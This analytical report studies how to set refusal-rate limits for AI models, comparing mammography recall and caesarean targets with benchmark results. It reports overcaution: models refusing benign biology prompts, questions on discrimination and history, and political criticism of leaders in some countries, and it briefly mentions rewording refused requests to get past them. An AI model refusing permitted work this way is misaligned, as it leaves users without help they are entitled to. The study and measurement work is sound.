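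The detection rate is also hard to measure because cancer is rare. A radiologist who finds four cancers in 1,000 mammograms has a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 10.2 per 1,000, running from below the minimum to well inside the top row of the table. *Addressing the Challenge of Assessing Physician-Level Screening Performance* proposes accepting a radiologist only if the whole interval satisfies the limit, which puts the burden of proof on the radiologist, as an equivalence test does on a supplier. Miglioretti and colleagues instead compared the measured rates directly with the limits, and warn against firm judgements from small numbers.

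A screening programme can recall few women and still find many cancers. In the screening data of *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the programme recalled 769 of 32,980 women (2.33%) and found 210 cancers (6.4 per 1,000 women). Its recall rate is below even the 3% floor in the top row, although it found enough cancers to qualify for that row. The comparison is not entirely fair, because more cancers had time to develop between this programme's two-yearly screenings than between the American mammograms, most of which were annual.

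### A floor that the scoring left out

Medicare publishes each hospital's recall rate, but its measure generally treats lower rates as better, down to zero. An independent review did not endorse the measure in the 2023 cycle, partly because the scores had so little relation to the recommended range. CMS records that hospitals that found fewer than 2.5 cancers per 1,000 women scored better on it than hospitals that found more.

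Between the 2022 and 2025 reports, the share of hospitals recalling fewer than 5% of women grew and the share above 12% shrank. A measure with only an upper limit would not have flagged the hospitals below 5%. The average fell from about 11% to 7%, a level the chair of the advisory panel considered close to ideal. One member credited both the measure and the spread of tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, but the figures do not show how much each contributed. Hospitals face no penalty for a bad score.

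The panel agreed unanimously that hospitals inside the range should rank above those outside it, but it disagreed on whether too few recalls are as bad as too many. One member argued that missing cancers is worse, yet both asymmetric scoring options the panel considered ranked hospitals with recall rates below 5% ahead of those with rates above 12%. Members also wanted hospitals to report cancer detection alongside recalls. Most preferred separate figures to a combined score. A combined score would have reduced the number of hospitals with enough cases from 3,343 to 860.

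### Different patients, different limits

Radiologists recall more women at a first screening than at later ones. AIHW's *Performance indicator 3*, part of Australia's official monitoring of breast screening, gives two reasons. A first screening is more likely to find an invasive cancer, and the radiologist has no earlier images for comparison. The British programme therefore sets separate ceilings of 7% for first screenings and 5% for later ones. *PB.16. Breast screening mammograms* (Sever, Pietrosanu and colleagues, 2014) reports five years of results from that programme, with recall rates of 9.1% for first screenings, 3.6% for later ones and 4.8% overall. The radiologists would have met a single 5% ceiling despite exceeding the 7% ceiling for first screenings. With the same two recall rates, they would have exceeded the single ceiling if first screenings had made up 40% of the total instead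 of 21%, because the overall rate would have been 5.8%.

Limits also vary with the purpose of the examination. *Diagnostic Mammography* describes separate criteria for following up an abnormal screening result and for investigating a lump. But establishing a range for each population takes effort. The Medicare panel knew that the 5% to 12% range was meant for women in general and might not suit older patients, but kept it because nobody had a better one.

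### The caesarean target

In 1985, experts convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) in Fortaleza, Brazil, concluded that there was "no justification for any region" to have a caesarean rate above 10% to 15%. They relied on the limited data then available, mainly from northern European countries with good outcomes at that rate (WHO, 2015). According to *WHO Statement on Caesarean Section Rates* (Betran, Torloni and colleagues, 2015), people came to read this regional ceiling as the ideal rate, and many wrongly applied it to individual hospitals.

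WHO reviewed the evidence again in 2014. Across countries, deaths of mothers and newborns fell as the caesarean rate rose to 10%, then did not change as it rose from 10% to 30%. Differences in wealth explained much of the apparent benefit, and there was too little data to study stillbirths or lasting injuries. *Caesarean target “too low”* (Colyer, 2015) reports on a separate study of 172 countries that put the best rate at around 19%. Both studies compared whole countries, so neither could show which women needed the operation.

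In a 2015 statement, WHO urged doctors to provide caesareans to women who need them rather than "striving to achieve a specific rate". It added that a rate recommended for a population cannot be the ideal rate for a hospital, because hospitals treat different patients. A specialist unit that takes its region's most difficult pregnancies should operate more often than a small local one.

England kept a target for longer. Maternity units there had been encouraged to keep caesareans to about 20% of births, according to the charity Tommy's in *Hospitals in England told to stop trying to limit the number c-section births*. In February 2022, NHS England told hospitals to stop using total caesarean rates to manage performance. Wilkinson (2022) reports in *Hospitals in England are told to stop using caesarean rates to assess performance* that it did so because hospitals might pursue targets that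 were "clinically inappropriate" or unsafe for individual women. The instruction followed a parliamentary report on the safety of maternity services.

The 1985 ceiling did not stop the worldwide caesarean rate from rising. WHO's *Caesarean section rates continue to rise, amid growing inequalities in access* puts it at about 7% in 1990 and 21% in 2021.

### Comparing hospitals by Robson group

WHO recommends that hospitals compare their caesarean rates within the ten groups of similar patients that the obstetrician Michael Robson proposed in 2001. Staff assign every woman to exactly one group using basic facts, such as whether she has given birth before, whether she has had a caesarean, how labour began, and the number and position of the babies. Group 1, for example, consists of first-time mothers at full term who go into labour naturally with a single baby lying head down.

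These groups depend on facts about the patient, not on the doctor's reason for operating. Betran and colleagues explain that earlier systems sorted caesareans by that reason and produced poor comparisons, because hospitals defined the reasons differently. Refusal limits for each task domain would have the same weakness if evaluators sorted requests by the model's stated reason for refusing, so evaluators should assign the domain from the request alone.

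Caesarean rates differ widely between the groups. *Risk adjustment models for interhospital comparison of CS rates* analyses 64,423 births in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna. The rate was 6.3% in group 3, women who had given birth before without a caesarean and went into labour naturally at term. It was 93.6% in group 5, women who had already had a caesarean. If 10% of a hospital's patients were in group 5 instead of group 3, its total rate would be almost nine percentage points higher, even if its doctors behaved the same way. Adjusting for differences between patients changed the relative caesarean rates of 16 of the region's 25 hospitals by more than 10%. One hospital's rate fell from 39% to 19% above the reference rate.

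Grouping can also show that differences between patients do not explain a difference in hospitals' rates. *Limiting the caesarean section rate in low risk pregnancies is key* compares the Flemish hospitals with the lowest and highest caesarean rates, 9.1% and 26.3%. Among low-risk pregnancies in groups 1 and 2, the rates were 4.6% and 24.6%, so the higher rate was more than five times the lower, compared with about three times overall.

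A hospital's past decisions also affect its future mix of patients. The low-rate Flemish hospital had few women in group 5 because it had performed few caesareans in earlier years. Refusals may change an AI system's traffic too, since Kireyev found that some users stop writing after a refusal.

Robson's groups leave out some characteristics of the mothers and of how hospitals organise care, as Quibel, Rozenberg and colleagues (2021) point out in *Variation between hospital caesarean delivery rates when Robson's classification is considered*. Similarly, two hospitals' clinical questions can differ in ways that the label "clinical" does not capture.

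### How far the comparison with refusals holds

The arithmetic of mammography resembles that of safety refusals. If five women in 1,000 have cancer, finding all of them instead of none raises the recall rate by only half a percentage point, so the rate mostly measures false alarms. Both kinds of error cause harm, and the women screened differ from place to place. Experts respond by judging recall and detection together, which supports pairing a ceiling on f with a floor on h.

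But women who are recalled get a better test, and the clinic can then tell most of them that they don't have cancer. When a model refuses an acceptable request, the refusal is usually final and the user gets no such correction, so the false-alarm rates that radiologists tolerate are a poor guide to an acceptable f. The clinic also learns from the further tests which recalls were right, whereas an AI operator can learn which refusals were right only by having people review the refused requests.

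Mammogram results can also be checked against later diagnoses. Miglioretti and colleagues counted a woman as having cancer if she received a diagnosis within a year of the mammogram and before her next screening. Refusals often can't be checked this way. No later event shows whether a model should have answered a borderline question about drug doses, and two qualified reviewers may never agree. Caesareans are more like refusals in this respect. Betran and colleagues write that only the professionals caring for a woman can judge whether she needs one, and after a healthy birth it may be impossible to know what would have happened without the operation.

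People can reword requests that a model refuses, as PRISM Eval's automated tool did for MLCommons, whereas tumours do not change their appearance to get past a particular radiologist. A model's rate of correct refusals on a fixed set of prompts can therefore be far higher than its rate with determined users.

AI evaluators can measure h directly, a large advantage over most radiology clinics, which cannot count the cancers they miss. The clinics' inability to do so is the best argument for a floor on the recall rate, but that argument is much weaker for a floor on the overall refusal rate of a model that anyone can test.

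## Benchmark evidence on misallocated refusals

Real models, like the invented systems A and B, can refuse the same share of requests but make very different errors. In *BioFirewall*, Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026) showed language models 200 protein sequences and asked whether each was hazardous. Half were toxin proxies, used to avoid testing with real dangerous proteins, and half were benign controls. Two of Anthropic's models often declined to give a verdict.

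| Model | Toxin proxies refused | Benign controls refused | Overall refusal rate, r | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57 of 100 | 37 of 100 | 47% | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 44.5% | 0.53 |

Both models would meet a requirement that r fall between 40% and 50%, although Sonnet 5 refused twice as many benign sequences as Opus 4.8 and fewer toxin proxies. Their r values are close because half the test sequences count as harmful. If only 2% did, the same error rates would give an r of 37.4% for Sonnet 5 and 19.1% for Opus 4.8.

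Ali and colleagues also ran the two models on a larger set of 844 sequences that includes these 200. Sonnet 5 refused 82.8% of the toxin proxies and 37.6% of the benign controls, while Opus 4.8 refused 76.3% and 6.6%. Their overall refusal rates were 63.4% and 46.4%, respectively, so Sonnet 5 would now fail under the same band and Opus 4.8 would pass. This is the right result only by luck, because toxin proxies made up 57% of the larger set, and a model that refused all of them and nothing else would have an r of 57% and fail.

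One could count all 183 refusals in the table as false, because every request asked for a safety check that a biosecurity team would want the model to complete. Ali and colleagues also point out that a refusal reflects a developer's policy and is not a finding that the sequence is hazardous. Here, J measures how closely refusals follow the hazard, which is not quite the same as how often they are right.

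### A biology test with matched prompts

For *RefusalBench*, Weidener and colleagues built 47 sets of three prompts. Each set keeps the task the same, such as designing a protein that binds tightly to a target, and varies the danger by changing only the target. The target is a human protein in the benign version and a protein from a serious pathogen, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, in the borderline version. In the dual-use version, it is a toxin or a protein from an organism under strict legal controls.

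In May 2026 the team sent each of the 141 prompts five times to 19 models, with a system prompt describing the model as a helpful research assistant in computational biology. Three other language models classified most of the replies by majority vote. All three disagreed on only 2% of replies, nearly always about the kind of refusal rather than whether the model had refused. A separate control set has 15 prompts that ask for practical help with a plainly harmful goal and mention no medical or defensive purpose. The table gives results for nine models, with J calculated first from the dual-use prompts and then from the control prompts.

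| Model | r | Benign refused (f) | Dual-use refused | Control refused | J, dual-use | J, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100% | 100% | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 75.0% | 32.9% | 100% | 100% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% | 0.79 | 0.97 |
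| GPT-5.4 Mini | 20.7% | 4.3% | 42.1% | 10.7% | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% | 0.13 | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 2.7% | 0.4% | 6.8% | 89.3% | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.1% | 0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.00 | 0.01 |

On identical prompts, the refusal rate r ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 refused almost as many prompts about ordinary human proteins as about toxins. Grok 4.20 refused about half as many prompts overall and was far more selective, refusing 3.0% of benign prompts, 54.0% of borderline ones and 81.7% of dual-use ones. A buyer who used r to measure safety would rank Kimi K2.6 first and Grok 4.20 seventh.

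A developer's newer model can have a higher r than its predecessor and still be worse. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 gave almost identical results. Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had usually answered, 21 of them benign, and no prompt moved the other way. The earlier versions already refused every dual-use prompt, so Opus 4.7 could not refuse any more of those. Benign refusals rose from 32.9% in Opus 4.5 to 76.6% in Opus 4.7, and J fell from 0.67 to 0.23. A buyer would need a ceiling on benign refusals to detect this decline, because Opus 4.7 does better than the earlier versions against a floor on r and the same against a floor on dual-use refusals.

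Weidener and colleagues attribute the Claude refusals to Anthropic's whole service rather than to the models alone. The judges gave 99.8% of these refusals the same reason label, which suggests that they came from a filter with a few standard replies. A buyer who wants the refusals fixed needs to know whether they come from the model or another part of the service.

The Claude models also refused at similar rates whatever the system prompt, unlike some competitors. On a subset of 36 prompts, with 12 at each risk level, Amazon's Nova Pro refused nothing under three of the four alternative system prompts. The fourth told it to decline anything that could plausibly help someone develop harmful biological agents, and to refuse when in doubt. Under that prompt, Nova Pro refused 86.7% of the time, so it must have refused at least 60% of the benign prompts, even if it refused every borderline and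 dual-use one.

### Task domains and hedged answers

The four Claude models in the test refused an average of 43.8% of benign prompts. Their refusal rate depended heavily on the task, even though every benign prompt concerned a human protein.

| Task | Benign prompts | Refused by the Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting a protein's structure | 5 | 10.1% |
| Designing a laboratory protocol | 5 | 25.0% |
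| Writing analysis scripts | 5 | 27.0% |
| Designing a binding protein | 9 | 33.9% |
| Designing a new protein | 6 | 39.2% |
| Designing a sequence | 6 | 48.3% |
| Designing an enzyme | 8 | 83.6% |
| Making a protein more stable | 3 | 100% |

These models would pass a 50% ceiling on the average refusal rate, although a company that designs enzymes could hardly use them. Before the test, Weidener and colleagues ranked the tasks by how directly someone could use the output, and the models broadly refused more often as the output became more directly usable. The pattern therefore looks like a policy of refusing certain kinds of work, even when the target is harmless.

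Across all three risk levels, GPT-5.5 refused 97% of scripting prompts and 57% of structure predictions, roughly the reverse of the Claude pattern. A buyer who set limits only on the domains where one supplier refused too much could therefore miss the next supplier's problem. The domain figures are also rough. The 100% for stability comes from three prompts, which is enough to justify a closer look but far too few to enforce a limit.

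The refusal rate r does not count partial compliance. Nine of the 19 models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave hedged, incomplete help with at least a tenth of them. Gemini 3.1 Pro and MiniMax M2.7 had similar refusal rates (17.0% and 14.0%), but Gemini 3.1 Pro hedged on 64.3% of the prompts and answered 16.2% in full, while MiniMax M2.7 answered 64.7% in full. DeepSeek R1 refused none of the prompts and hedged on 36.2%.

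It is unclear whether the hedging protects anyone, so a buyer cannot assume that a hedged reply is a milder form of correct refusal. Only about a third of the nine models' hedged replies gave a safety reason, and Weidener and colleagues have not yet studied whether such replies leave out the dangerous part. Hedging was more common on benign prompts than on dual-use ones. If hedged replies counted as refusals, the average refusal rate would rise from 20.0% to 38.0% for benign prompts and from 41.8% to 55.3% for dual-use ones, and the average J would fall from 0.22 to 0.17.

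### Whether refusing the dual-use prompts was right

The study's weakest point is that the first version of J counts every refusal of a dual-use prompt as correct, even though those prompts describe legitimate research. One asks for a protein that binds a bacterial toxin, which might be the start of an antidote. Weidener and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell justified refusals of such prompts from excessive ones, and that independent experts would have to decide.

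The ranking changes if the experts agree with the researchers. Suppose a licensed vaccine laboratory considers all 141 prompts acceptable. Every refusal in the main test is then false, so f equals r, and only the control prompts can measure the correct refusal rate, h. J becomes 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.87 for Nemotron 3 Super, 0.54 for Grok 4.20 and 0.25 for Claude Opus 4.5. Grok 4.20 drops from first place to fifth. The laboratory and a public chatbot service could therefore reasonably choose different models from the same results.

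*RefusalBench* offers the second version of J, which compares the control prompts with the benign ones. With this version, Grok 4.20 stays first, but Gemini 3.1 Pro moves from eighth to second and GPT-5.4 Mini falls from fifth to sixteenth. Weidener and colleagues prefer the first version because distinguishing matched prompts is harder, and they advise anyone who reports J to state which version they used. The second version is safer for an acceptance test, since few people would dispute that a model should refuse the control prompts.

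The result for GPT-5.4 Mini looks odd, because it refused 42.1% of the dual-use prompts but only 10.7% of the more harmful control prompts. The classification method may explain part of the gap. For the control prompts, the team searched the first 600 characters of each reply for stock refusal phrases instead of using the three judges. On a sample of 150 replies, the two methods agreed 97.3% of the time, and all four disagreements were refusals that the phrase search had missed. GPT-5.4 Mini deflected or changed the task in 14.9% of its replies to dual-use prompts, and a phrase search could easily miss such indirect refusals.

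The definition of a refusal also changes within the paper. The methods section includes explicit refusals and non-responsive replies, such as truncated ones. The results section includes explicit refusals and deflections, and a supplementary note describes the main test as counting all three types of reply. GPT-5.4 Mini's dual-use refusal rate is 31.0%, 42.1% or 45.9% under the three definitions. The rates for Grok 4.20 and the Claude models don't change with the definition, so the main contrasts hold.

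A note in *RefusalBench* shows how much a model's refusal rate can depend on whether non-responsive replies count as refusals. In the experiment with different system prompts, one judge put 58.1% of the replies it assessed in this category, including long technical answers. Counting the category would have raised DeepSeek R1's refusal rate with no system prompt from 15.0% to 93.3%, but *RefusalBench* excluded it. The note also lists the model's benign refusal rate in the main test as 11.9%, whereas the results give 0.4%. *RefusalBench* does not explain the difference, but the note's figure presumably includes non-responsive replies. A 5% ceiling on f would reject the model at 11.9% and pass it at 0.4%.

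The control set is better for identifying bad models than for certifying good ones. Weidener and colleagues expect a well-aligned model to refuse at least 95% of these prompts. Seven models refused all 15 prompts on all five runs, but the lower limit on their true refusal rate is only about 80% if the prompts, and not the repeated runs, count as independent. Llama 3.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. Under the same assumption, their true rates are probably below 23%, so all three would clearly fail any serious floor on h. The team withholds the prompts for safety reasons, so outsiders cannot judge whether each one deserves a refusal.

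### Everyday subjects and a second judge

Biology is an unusual domain, and the models' false refusals are distributed differently elsewhere. *SSP-Bench* uses 684 harmless prompts on sensitive subjects, which a language model wrote based on Wikipedia articles. Two people checked 200 of them and agreed that 198 were benign. The 24 models tested refused about 8% of the prompts on average. The rate was 16.3% for hate and discrimination and 13.3% for sensitive historical and political subjects, but 3.3% for illegal activities and 2.5% for unethical behaviour.

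A model with these average rates would meet a 10% ceiling on f while refusing one in six questions about discrimination. A history teacher would notice these refusals much sooner than a crime writer would. The selection favoured prompts on which models disagree, so ordinary users probably meet fewer refusals than these figures suggest.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The ranking of models on these prompts had a tau of 0.60 with OR-Bench and −0.16 with XSTest, and the second figure is statistically indistinguishable from no relationship. One likely reason for the poor agreement with XSTest is that it is close to saturated, so a handful of refusals determines the order. Meeting a refusal-rate limit on XSTest is therefore weak evidence of how a model will treat questions about discrimination or politics.

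Averaging different tests into one safety score can hide misallocated refusals. HELM Safety, a public leaderboard, combines XSTest with tests of how models respond to harmful requests. Among ten models that *SSP-Bench* also tested, those with better XSTest scores tended to do worse on its newly written harmful prompts (tau −0.51). In HELM's average, a model can make up for harmful answers by refusing fewer harmless questions. A buyer who sets a minimum for the combined score does not know which of these two errors the minimum limits.

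Whether a model meets an absolute limit can also depend on which judge scores its replies. *SSP-Bench* used two language models to judge the same replies by 20 models to harmful prompts. The judges ranked the models in much the same order (tau 0.87), but one was far more lenient, partly because its policy has no category for harms such as manipulation or harassment. A requirement that at least 90% of replies be safe would pass 9 of the 20 models with the stricter judge and 18 with the lenient one. GPT-4o scored 42.0% with the stricter judge and 92.6% with the lenient one.

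The published figures are not fully consistent either. Gemma 3 27B has a safe-response rate of 85.5% in the main ranking but 13.5% in the comparison of judges, although the same judge produced both figures. The model listed as "GPT-5" in the rankings is actually the smaller GPT-5 mini. A buyer could use this benchmark to compare candidate models, but would need to specify the judge and the exact model version before writing one of its numbers into a contract.

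### Refusing too much over faulty documents

A second benchmark called *RefusalBench*, by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), tests whether a model declines to answer when the documents supplied with a question are faulty. It measures abstention rather than safety refusals, but it separates the same two errors. The team took 100 questions that all the leading models had answered correctly and used language models to alter each question or its source passage. The model should refuse if the change introduces a contradiction or removes a necessary fact, but should still answer if the change adds only a slight ambiguity. Because the models could answer the original questions, a refusal of a slightly altered one is unlikely to reflect ignorance.

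GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, so it would pass a 95% floor on correct refusals. But it also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions. It identified the right fault only 54.1% of the time, which matters because a user who believes a fact is missing when two sources actually conflict will look for the wrong remedy.

Some of those false refusals may have been defensible, since the slight alterations introduce some doubt. But a human expert approved 93.1% of the 180 altered questions they checked, so there are too few bad questions to explain a 60% rate. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the result illustrates a kind of failure rather than the state of current models.

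In this test, models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones (a correlation of −0.78). *SSP-Bench* found a similar trade-off. Claude 3.5 Haiku responded safely to 99.3% of harmful prompts but refused 32.2% of harmless ones, while Gemini 3 Flash responded safely to only 55.5% of harmful prompts and refused no harmless ones. But Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no relationship between the two errors. The trade-off is evidently common but avoidable. Claude Haiku 4.5 responded safely to 93.2% of the harmful prompts in *SSP-Bench* and refused only 3.2% of the harmless ones, and in the biology test Grok 4.20 refused few benign prompts and many dual-use ones. A developer who says safety requires a high f should have to explain why these models have a low one.

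### Limits applied to the 19 biology models

The table applies different limits to real models, using the biology results. For each limit, it gives the range of J, calculated from the dual-use prompts, among the models that pass. The last two columns give the worst result among those models on each kind of error.

| Limit | Models that pass | J, dual-use | Highest benign refusal rate | Lowest control refusal rate |
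|---|---|---|---|---|
| r at most 10% | 11 | 0.00 to 0.13 | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| r at least 70% | 5 | 0.04 to 0.68 | 91.5% | 100% |
| r from 60% to 80% | 4 | 0.30 to 0.68 | 57.9% | 100% |
| r from 33% to 67% | 2 | 0.30 to 0.79 | 57.9% | 100% |
| J at least 0.6 | 4 | 0.67 to 0.79 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Benign at most 5% | 12 | 0.00 to 0.79 | 4.3% | 1.3% |
| Dual-use at least 80% | 7 | 0.04 to 0.79 | 91.5% | 100% |
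| Benign at most 5%, dual-use at least 80% | 1 | 0.79 | 3.0% | 100% |
| Benign at most 5%, control at least 80% | 3 | 0.06 to 0.79 | 3.8% | 89.3% |

Every limit on r alone lets through a model with a serious fault. The 10% ceiling passes the three models that answered nearly all the control prompts. The 60% to 80% band passes GPT-5.5, which refused most benign prompts, and rejects Grok 4.20 for refusing too little.

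The best possible limits on r for this test are 33% and 67%, because they follow from the mix of prompts. A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones will score between 33% and 67%, depending on how many of the borderline third it refuses. Any score outside that range proves that the model departs from this ideal, so Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 rightly fail. GPT-5.5 still passes, with false refusals that happen to bring its total to 65.8%.

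A minimum for J is a better condition, but a model that often makes one kind of error can still meet it by rarely making the other. *RefusalBench* describes a J above 0.6 as high discrimination. Three of the four models above that level are Claude models that refused about a third of the benign prompts and qualified because they refused every dual-use prompt. An operator of a public service might accept that tradeoff, but a drug company probably would not.

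Only the paired limits in the table keep both of the last two columns at reasonable levels. They also make the disagreement about dual-use research explicit, because the buyer has to decide whether a model should refuse those prompts. A limit on r doesn't require that decision. A buyer who thinks a model should refuse them can choose only Grok 4.20, while a buyer who cares only about openly harmful requests can also choose Gemini 3.1 Pro or Nemotron 3 Super.

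Paired limits need more prompts than this benchmark has, even without separate ceilings for each domain. Grok 4.20 scored 81.7% on 47 dual-use prompts and 3.0% on 47 benign prompts. If only the prompts count as independent, the true rate could be from 68% to 90% on dual-use prompts and as high as 12% on benign ones. A buyer who required proof that both rates met the limits would have to reject all 19 models or pay for a larger test.

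## Experiments that change who is asking

Even a much larger test's results apply only to the users whose requests it included. Suppose a hospital measures a false refusal rate of 2% among visitors to its website and 6.5% among its nurses. The nurses may be asking different questions, which may justify a different limit. Or the model may be refusing nurses when it would answer anyone else who asked the same thing, which is a defect that a higher limit for nurses would hide.

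Experimenters can test whether refusals depend on the user, the language, the country concerned or the form of the input by changing these and keeping the request otherwise the same. *PowerBench* (2026) tests for bias in how models handle requests that would shift power between people, so it compares refusals across similar requests and gives little weight to the overall refusal rate.

### Adjusting for the mix of prompts

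Al Hasan and Biswas faced the same problem in their audit of 21 open models. They compared refusals of prompts about 13 demographic groups in ToxiGen, a machine-written collection of about 251,000 statements, half of them toxic. If a larger share of the statements about one group is toxic, a model will refuse more prompts about that group even when it treats all groups alike. Suppose a model refuses 60% of toxic prompts and 10% of benign ones, whichever group they mention. If 70% of the prompts about one group are toxic and 30% of those about another, its raw refusal rates for the two groups are 45% and 25%.

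The adjustment works out what each group's rate would be if its prompts had the same toxic share as the whole collection:

adjusted rate = p·h_g + (1 − p)·f_g.

Here p is the toxic share of the collection, and h_g and f_g are the shares of toxic and benign prompts about group g that the model refuses. With p at 50%, both groups in the example have an adjusted rate of 35%, and the 20-point gap disappears. The raw rate minus the adjusted rate is the part that comes from the mix:

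Δ = (p_g − p)·(h_g − f_g),

where p_g is the toxic share of the prompts about group g.

In the real data, the adjustment changes little. The largest Δ in the audit's table for ToxiGen is 1.16 percentage points, for Llama-3-8B on prompts about physical disability. (The paper's text reports 2.16 points for another model, Teuken, but its highest value in the table is 0.88.) Differences between groups are much larger. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latinos, compared with 8.6% of all benign prompts. The toxic share cannot explain these differences, because every prompt in the comparison is benign. For prompts about Jewish people, the mix of toxic and benign prompts makes the raw rate look slightly better, by 0.53 points. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a positive Δ as over-protection of a group, but by their formula Δ measures only the mix,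 and over-protection would appear as a high f_g.

Anyone can send these prompts about a group, but its members probably send more of them than other people do. Llama-3-8B refused one message that only expressed pride in being Jewish. A Jewish community organisation could therefore see a higher f than other customers because of what its members write about, but those refusals would still be mistakes.

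### Reweighting to a new population

The hospital can use a similar calculation before it gives a model to new users. Suppose it has tested the model on 500 acceptable prompts of each of three types and knows roughly how often each group of users sends each type.

| Type of question | f in the test | Share of website questions | Share of nurses' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General health | 1% | 80% | 50% |
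| Medicines and doses | 4% | 15% | 35% |
| Overdose and poisoning | 12% | 5% | 15% |

Multiplying each rate by its share and adding the results gives 2.0% for the website. For the nurses it gives

0.50 × 1% + 0.35 × 4% + 0.15 × 12% = 3.7%,

with a sampling error of about 0.9 points either way. Now suppose the hospital labels 1,000 acceptable requests from nurses and finds that the model refused 6.5% of them. Of the 4.5-point difference from the website, the mix of questions accounts for 1.7 points and leaves 2.8 unexplained. The uncertainty on that 2.8 is about 1.8 points either way, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

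The hospital can also adjust its overall ceiling to the mix. If it sets ceilings of 2%, 6% and 15% for the three types, the overall ceiling is 3.25% for the website and 5.35% for the nurses, whose rate of 6.5% exceeds it. If the hospital had instead looked at the nurses' rate and set their ceiling at 8%, they would have passed, and nobody would have looked for the missing 2.8 points.

The unexplained part does not yet prove unequal treatment, because nurses' overdose questions may be more technical than the ones in the test. To find out, the hospital can remove every sign of who wrote the nurses' real requests and send the model both the original and edited versions. If the model refuses both equally often, the questions themselves are the cause, and dividing them into finer types would improve the prediction but require more test prompts.

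Reweighting the overall refusal rate, r, instead of f works only if the harmful share within each type also stays the same. Effects can combine, too. A model might refuse lawyers far more often in English than in German, and separate tests of profession and language would miss this. Reweighting can't give a rate for a type of input that the test left out.

### Requests with a picture attached

Pictures are one such type. Zhang and colleagues found that a blank white image moved the refusal threshold of most of the open models they tested. They used 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, none of which mentions a picture. The table shows four of their 22 model set-ups. Shifts are in the same units as the threshold c, and a positive shift means the model became stricter.

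| Model | Harmful refused, text only | Harmful refused, blank image | Harmless refused, text only | Harmless refused, blank image | Shift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% | 96.8% | 40.0% | 74.1% | +0.73 (0.62 to 0.84) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% | 92.5% | 4.5% | 15.6% | +0.69 (0.60 to 0.78) |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning off | 99.2% | 99.1% | 87.4% | 83.9% | −0.11 (−0.24 to 0.00) |
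| MiMo-VL-7B, reasoning on | 90.7% | 71.0% | 22.9% | 3.0% | −0.95 (−1.05 to −0.86) |

On these requests, Gemma-3-12B would easily meet a 10% ceiling on f in a text-only test. It would exceed the ceiling once about half of the requests came with an image, even though the model and the questions were the same. MiMo-VL would appear to improve because its false refusals would nearly vanish, but it would answer three times as many harmful requests.

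The picture's content hardly mattered. An ordinary photograph shifted each model's threshold by about as much as the blank image did (a correlation of 0.97 across the set-ups). Filler text of the same length did not reproduce the effect in 11 of the 15 set-ups that had a clear shift to compare it with.

Real users attach pictures to ask about what they show, for example a rash, so these requests differ from text requests in content as well as format. An operator should test requests with pictures separately and reweight the results as the mix of picture and text requests changes. The blank-image result doesn't justify a looser limit for requests with pictures, because a blank image is not evidence about what the user wants.

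### The country a request is about

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes an experiment that keeps the user the same and changes the country under discussion. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. In March 2026 it sent ten models seven kinds of request in English from an Australian internet address. Two asked for critical material (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three for a yes-or-no opinion, and two for content that justified or depicted violence.

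Each request named a leader or institution, chosen from four in each of ten places. Five of the places actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five do not (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US). The Board ran everything five times and collected 13,524 responses. Its automatic labels matched human labels on 97% of a sample of 390.

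| Model | Critical material refused, permissive places | Critical material refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |
| All ten models | 14% | 34% |

In the Board's regression, the odds of a refusal are 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a 95% interval from 2.75 to 27.1. The averages in the last row imply an odds ratio of only about 3.2, because averaging over models that refuse often and models that never refuse shrinks it. The interval is wide because the Board compared only ten places, and repeating each prompt doesn't add to that number.

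Opinion requests showed no such gap (41% for both groups of places), and neither did violent ones (94% for permissive places and 92% for restrictive ones). Pooling all seven kinds of request would give refusal rates of about 48% and 54%, so a ceiling on the pooled rate would not reveal the 20-point gap on flyers and limericks.

The gap is hard to defend as protection for users who could go to prison for a flyer, because the requests came from Australia, where the flyers are legal. When refusing, the models sometimes cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. They were also inconsistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles every time but refused every time for Xi Jinping and the king of Thailand, sometimes explaining that it would not criticise any political leader.

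Local law does not fully explain the pattern either. Taiwan protects political speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. (The Board's Taiwan figures for several other models do not match the rates it gives elsewhere and may be mislabeled.) The Board did not identify a cause or test whether users inside the restrictive countries are refused more often.

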